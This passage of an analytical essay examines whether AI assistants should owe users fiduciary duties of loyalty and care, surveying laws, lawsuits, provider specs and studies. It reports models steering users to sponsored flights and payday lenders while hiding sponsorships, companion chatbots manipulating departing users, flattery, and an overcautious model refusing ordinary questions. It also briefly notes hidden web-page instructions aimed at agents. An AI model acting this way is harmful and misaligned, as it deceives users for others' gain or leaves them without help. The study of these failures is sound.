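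Loyalty doesn't require obedience. A lawyer doesn't betray her client by refusing to help him commit a crime. But a provider that is free to override its users for their own good could repeat the paternalism that medical ethicists spent decades trying to eliminate. Erickson thinks that when a user asks which vape to buy, the assistant can mention the risks and still answer the question, because an adviser isn't a moral authority.

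Lange's duty of good faith goes further in protecting users from paternalism, perhaps too far. Suppose a provider discovers that its assistant flatters people and trains it to disagree more often. Loyalty and candour seem to require the change. But some users had set up their assistants to be agreeable, and if the provider is acting on its own view of their welfare, good faith requires special justification and perhaps a setting that lets them choose. This requirement seems right for tone, since Dana may want bad news put kindly, but wrong for substance. A solicitor can be gentle if her client asks, but she is no longer advising him if she tells him he will win whatever the evidence.

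### People on the other side

Dana's assistant also writes to other people. Suppose she tells it to falsely inform her flour supplier that another mill has offered better terms, or to persuade an eighteen-year-old employee that he isn't owed overtime. A duty of loyalty to Dana wouldn't protect either of them, and it might even encourage the assistant to try harder to persuade them.

But professionals have duties besides loyalty. The rules that limit what American lawyers may tell outsiders apply however loyal the lawyer is. Applbaum's argument also implies that Dana can't authorise her assistant to deceive her employee if she may not do so herself. There is less reason to let assistants bluff, too, because a teenager reading a fluent, official-sounding email about his wages hasn't accepted bluffing as an insurer has. Assistants therefore need a rule against deceiving outsiders that doesn't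 depend on who the user is. The English solicitors' code is a better model for such a rule than the American one because it forbids misleading clients and others alike.

Lange's theory leaves room for such a rule. He allows providers to change an assistant in order to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect third parties, if that is the real reason and they tell users about the change. He leaves conflicts between users for later work. Such conflicts could be common, because the supplier may be using the same provider's assistant to reply to Dana. A law firm normally couldn't act for both sides of their dispute. The objection to the provider doing so is weaker if it keeps the two conversations separate and has no stake in the result, because it then looks more like a telephone company. But a provider that adjusted its assistants to favour quick agreement would affect both sides of every such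 negotiation.

### Does the label excuse the business model?

Khan and Pozen feared that talk of fiduciaries would invite "an enervating complacency" about the power of dominant companies. Lange takes this danger seriously and warns that providers may adopt a few internal procedures, claim to have complied, and leave the conflict between revenue and users' welfare intact. He wants his account to supplement regulation and competition policy, not replace them, but companies could still use the word "fiduciary" in their marketing despite his warning.

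A fiduciary duty seems to have improved the annuities that American brokers sold, even though they could still earn commissions. But that probably depended on customers who might sue, and Dana is less likely to learn that she has a reason to sue. She knows she paid 24%, but she doesn't know that the assistant would have recommended the bank if the lender hadn't been paying. So the same duty could achieve less for AI than it did for annuities, unless providers also have to keep records that an outsider can inspect. Lange's proposals include such records, along with independent reviews of training and a separation between the staff responsible for engagement and the staff who shape the assistant's behaviour.

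Some people would regulate chatbots without imposing a duty of loyalty. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) proposes requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from chatbots designed for widespread use by minors, much as the law already does for toys and cars. Such a duty is easier to explain than a fiduciary one, and it could cover many of the worst cases. But it wouldn't help Dana with her loan, because an assistant that steers her to an expensive lender may be working as its provider intended. ZwillGen likewise observes that product liability deals with defects and safety, and that a safe product isn't necessarily loyal to its user.

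Regulators could also ban particular conflicts of interest, as Britain did with commissions on retail investments. A provider that may not take money from lenders has no reason to hide the cheaper loan, and nobody has to reconstruct how its assistant reached a recommendation. A duty of loyalty would still help with conflicts that regulators hadn't foreseen. But if lawmakers imposed the duty and still allowed the payments, Dana would probably end up with the 24% loan even though the provider called itself a fiduciary.

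## Do current rules and AI assistants meet such a standard?

Lawmakers have mostly not given AI providers the duties of an adviser. The rules in force mainly forbid harmful conduct by anyone, though a few impose part of a professional's duty or bar software from a profession altogether.

### Rules already in force

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Nobody may sell or use a system in the EU that relies on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to distort people's choices, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving intent.

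This ban applies equally to a car dealer's chatbot and a hospital's, whether or not the user trusted the system. It also sets a high threshold for a breach. When Dana, the baker, followed her assistant's advice and took the 24% loan, she paid about $9,600 more than her bank would have charged. A regulator would have to show that leaving out the totals was a manipulative or deceptive technique, that she would otherwise have gone to the bank, and that $9,600 is significant harm. A solicitor who took a secret commission from the lender would be in breach of fiduciary duty even if none of these points were proved.

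The Act separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of aiming predatory financial products at people in poor neighbourhoods. This ban gives vulnerable people extra protection, but the requirement of significant harm still applies.

American states have been more willing to regulate particular relationships. On 24 March 2026, Washington's governor signed HB 2225, which sets transparency and safety requirements for chatbots and lets people sue over violations. According to Jones Walker's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026), the law targets "manipulative engagement techniques", such as a chatbot acting as a minor's romantic partner. Like the bans on therapists and lawyers having sexual relationships with clients, this rule concerns a kind of relationship and applies even if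 the chatbot doesn't lie. But the law imposes no general duty to serve the user's interests. California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah have passed similar measures.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots imposes more of a professional's duty. Companies must label any advertisement in the conversation and generally may not use what users confide to choose which advertisements to show them. This is close to Balkin's idea of a duty attached to information.

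Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 by forbidding anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and record-keeping, but may not let it counsel clients or make treatment decisions. The state therefore didn't have to work out what a machine therapist owes its patients. The law's weakness is that it depends heavily on what counts as therapy. Dana's conversations before bed might do her as much good or harm as therapy, but a company that calls its product a companion has a reasonable argument that the law doesn't cover it.

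### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the main attempt to write an adviser's duties into American federal law. Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Much of the bill concerns competition. Large online platforms would have to admit AI agents their users choose, so Dana could send another company's agent to shop for her. In return, the agents would have to behave in what Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) calls a "fiduciary-like manner", since they may have access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards.

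The office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) summarises the June draft, under which an agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would have to exercise the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for her. Users could not waive these duties, which makes the draft stricter than most fiduciary law. The introduced bill keeps similar duties and also restricts the use of people's data for advertising and profiling.

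The draft is weaker on commissions. The office's summary suggests that an agent's provider could earn money from affiliate links when a user buys something, as long as the agent has not put its own interests above the user's. The provider would face the same temptation as an American broker, who works under a similar rule. The lender that paid to get Dana as a customer could keep making such payments.

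The bill would also let private bodies certify agents, and a certified provider would be presumed to have complied unless the evidence showed otherwise, whereas under undue influence law the presumption runs against the trusted party. The records the bill requires would still give investigators some evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so penalties could be substantial even if each user had lost only a few dollars.

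Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't say who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction, such as a request to "book a good hotel in New York". The firm also expects sellers to try to influence agents instead of people, sometimes by hiding instructions in a web page. A loyal agent could still steer its user badly if someone else had manipulated it. The bill is written for agents that users authorise to act on large platforms, so an assistant that only recommended a loan in conversation would probably fall outside it.

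### Lawsuits over advice

Judges may have to decide what AI providers owe their users before Congress does. On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death that February. According to Sen, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss symptoms that could have been serious. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the case involved an older version of ChatGPT.

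In July 2026 a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking care for dizziness before he suffered a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide, and OpenAI denied responsibility. Megan Garcia had earlier sued Character.AI, which runs a companion app, and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. All of these are allegations, and the settlement doesn't establish whether Garcia's were true.

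According to Sen, a growing number of these cases raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a defective product or an interactive service that offers information. Neither description makes OpenAI the user's adviser. If a doctor had told Wan to hide a change of medication from her other doctors, a court would compare that advice with what a competent doctor would have said. In a product case, the parties mostly argue about whether the company could have designed the system more safely. A product claim may be enough for people who were physically injured, but American product liability law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

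### What the companies say their assistants should do

Providers have written rules for their own models that are in some respects stricter than the law. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its assistant, Claude. Both companies revise these documents, and this section discusses the Model Spec of December 2025 and the constitution of January 2026.

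Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis all count as steering. Anthropic allows Claude to influence people through evidence, argument, and accurate and relevant emotional appeals, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. Its constitution adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing them. This test is close to Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, applied to a single conversation. The adviser who arranged to meet her client on the anniversary of his wife's death would have failed it. Unlike the EU, neither company requires proof of harm before it counts something as manipulation.

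The documents also cover conflicts of interest. OpenAI's models may not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal, and Claude is not supposed to give Anthropic's interests special weight when it advises people. But many users meet these models through another business, such as a bank or a travel site, and both companies let such businesses shape what the assistant does. A business can restrict Claude to discussing the business's products, but it may not turn Claude against users, for example by having it create false urgency. A firm would therefore break Anthropic's rule if it had Claude tell customers that most people in their position sign this week when waiting would be just as good, although a human salesman could say the same thing.

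Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, allowing for differences such as Claude's inability to check whom it is talking to. OpenAI mostly treats legal, medical and financial questions as a reason for care. Its models should give useful information, be clear about their limits and suggest a professional when appropriate. Anthropic also expects Claude to be honest with people on the other side of a negotiation, even though it isn't acting for them. This is closer to the English solicitors' code than to the American rules that permit bluffing.

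Users could not easily enforce any of this. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the companies accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms left users with most of the risk of relying on an answer. Google's terms include a warning in capital letters not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice.

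Companies that sell software to law firms, by contrast, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent within set limits, because otherwise the firm might lose the legal protection for what clients tell it. Greenwood takes this as evidence that consumer terms reflect a choice by the market and could be different. That seems right, though Dana, unlike a law firm, can't insist on such a clause.

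The companies differ on advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says, and said it doesn't optimise for time spent in the app. The pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). Google already shows advertisements in the AI summaries above its search results. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertisements, partly because even separate ones would give the company a reason to keep people talking.

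OpenAI has tried to separate advertising from advice, while Anthropic has excluded advertising, much as Britain removed commissions on retail investments. Anthropic's policy is safer for users, but it is also good publicity for the company, which can reverse it. OpenAI's policy could work well if the separation holds, but outsiders can't easily check that.

### Sponsored recommendations

OpenAI's policy would forbid the arrangement that researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They had models act as the booking assistant on a travel site. The site's instructions, which the customer couldn't see, asked the model to prioritise flights from sponsoring airlines but left it free to do otherwise. When the customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at about half the price.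 The researchers chose the sponsors at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. A travel agency clerk would probably follow the same instruction, and many customers would expect that. The recommendation is a breach of loyalty only if the customer was entitled to treat the assistant as an adviser.

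What the models added is more worrying. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The model could book it or bring up the sponsored alternative first. The table gives results for five of the models. The last three columns cover only cases in which the model brought up the sponsored flight, averaged across customer types and reasoning settings.

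| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first experiment) | Described it more favourably | Left out the price | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 64% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

As Wu and colleagues describe it, the site asked the models only to give its sponsors priority. Nobody told them to praise the sponsored flight or keep quiet about the sponsorship. The models also went wrong in different ways, which a single loyalty score would hide. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight and hardly ever talked it up, but when it mentioned that flight, it almost never said why. Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always talked the flight up but was the most likely to admit the sponsorship.

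The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a ban on lying would not have applied, as with the engineer's broker. Failing to disclose a paid recommendation may still break the FTC's rules on deceptive advertising, which apply to every business.

The models went beyond their instructions more clearly in a test by Wu and colleagues. They were told to act as study assistants and to promote paid study services only when necessary for the student's benefit. When the student brought a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but most of the model families, except the GPT models and Llama 4 Maverick, also promoted a paid service. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31% of cases.

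The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off, on average to 64% of them, compared with 49% of disadvantaged customers. The researchers then varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%, and estimated how far each model's choice depended on a fixed leaning towards the sponsor, on the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth, and on the commission in dollars. Most models responded to the extra cost relative to wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. That is better than basing recommendations only on the sponsor's money, but a solicitor is not allowed to overcharge a client because the client can afford it.

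Instructing models to act only in the customer's interest didn't always help. Many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often than without the instruction, frequently over 90% of the time. This odd result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The paper also gives two different sets of figures for how often Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight, so its details for individual models warrant some caution.

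The worst results concerned payday loans, short-term loans at very high interest rates. The researchers told models that payday lenders were sponsors and had a user ask for help with money troubles. Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, told the Indian Express that all but one of the models recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. They promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand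 and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. That sample is too small to be sure, but the true figure is probably still very high.

The replication also shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. The researchers used another AI model to judge the replies, and an apparently harmless limit on the length of that model's output initially made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7% instead of about 65%.

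Maier and colleagues found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. But only people who suspect they need a comparison will ask for one, and somebody desperate for cash may have no better option than a payday loan.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all released newer models since these experiments, so the figures in the table may not describe the assistants people use today. But some of the open-weight models in the replication date from 2026, so the behaviour isn't confined to old systems.

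### When users say goodbye

The travel site's owner had asked for some favouritism, but it is harder to tell what the companies behind companion apps asked for. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a simulated user exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app.

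In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' definition. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving early or hinted at something they would miss, and a few described physically holding them back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations. The 37.4% also excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies; including it lowers the rate to about 31%.

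The audit can't show why the apps behaved this way. A company might have trained its model to hold on to users, or the model might have imitated clingy characters from fiction. On some of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, so another user may have written the possessive personality. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a company can avoid this behavior. Unlike the other apps, it sold no premium extras at the time, so it had less to gain from delaying users, but one app can't prove that this was the reason.

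The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In May 2025, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The researchers scripted its reply, so the manipulation was deliberate. After a polite farewell, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the chatbot said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics also kept people longer, but by less. People stayed because they were curious or, with the more aggressive tactics, because they were annoyed enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the person clearly said again that they wanted to leave.

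In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and said how they would react. On a 100-point scale of intention to quit the app, a reply that pretended to grab the user's arm scored 74, a neutral reply scored 46, and the "one more thing" reply scored 43. People rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they were no more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it. The most effective tactic was therefore also among the least likely to drive customers away, so competition would do little to discourage it.

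The EU's ban would probably not cover it either, because an extra 80 seconds of conversation is hardly significant harm. A rule about engagement techniques, like Washington's, suits the problem better. These results are from 2025, and the apps and their models may have changed since. The experiments depend less on any particular model, because the researchers supplied the crucial sentence themselves.

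### Flattery

Flattery can arise without any instruction or sponsor. According to Jones Walker, the *Science* study from March 2026 also found that users preferred the flattering answers and trusted them more. Training a model on users' ratings will therefore tend to make it flatter them, even if the company doesn't intend it to.

OpenAI found this out in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Lange's charge of disloyalty depends on the provider knowing that such feedback misleads, and after 2025 it is hard for any large provider to claim it didn't know.

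A version of the *Science* study was already circulating in October 2025, so it covers models at least a year old. Newer models may flatter people less, but replacing the models won't remove users' preference for flattery.

### Testing for loyalty

Most of these studies look for disloyalty, but Greenwood's report, commissioned by a Stanford project on loyal AI agents, tries to measure loyalty directly. He avoids the question of whether an AI agent is legally a fiduciary by writing the duties into a contract. One of them is not to let a seller's undisclosed payments influence a recommendation. He then checks whether the agent's replies comply with the contract.

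In April 2026 Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 47 scenarios, with the contract's duties in its instructions. Another AI model judged the replies and passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. GPT-4o mini always let people confirm a purchase before going ahead. It failed the other seven consumer scenarios because it was too cautious. When someone asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that the question fell outside its authority. It also declined to recommend a restaurant. Greenwood rightly counts these as failures, because a human adviser who used her duties as a reason to do nothing would also be failing her client.

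The evidence on conflicts of interest is very thin. Only three of the 47 scenarios gave the model a signal that a seller might be paying for recommendations. It passed all three, though the judge gave one reply only half marks because it didn't openly disclose any payments. In another scenario, the ideal reply disclosed a 5% commission, but nothing in the scenario indicated that there was one. The tests also leave out long conversations, attempts by outsiders to trick the agent, and incentives from training, which are where a provider's interests would probably do the most damage. Greenwood acknowledges these gaps and presents the results as a baseline, not as proof that any product is loyal.

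His test and the sponsorship study are therefore consistent. GPT-4o mini did well when told to be loyal and under little pressure to act otherwise, while the travel assistants did badly when the site's owner had asked them to be slightly disloyal.

Nobody has yet run a thorough test of this sort for financial advice, where the duties are clearest. In November 2026, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a paper on whether language models can meet an adviser's duties of care and loyalty. They compare these models with older "robo-advisers", which typically put customers into portfolios by fixed rules that a regulator can read. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), they propose a research agenda that includes ethical frameworks, software modules for compliance, and rules that regulators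 and developers design together. The abstract mentions no test results. A useful first test would have an assistant advise an engineer with $100,000 to invest, when its provider earns more from one of the two funds, and check whether it tells her about the fees.
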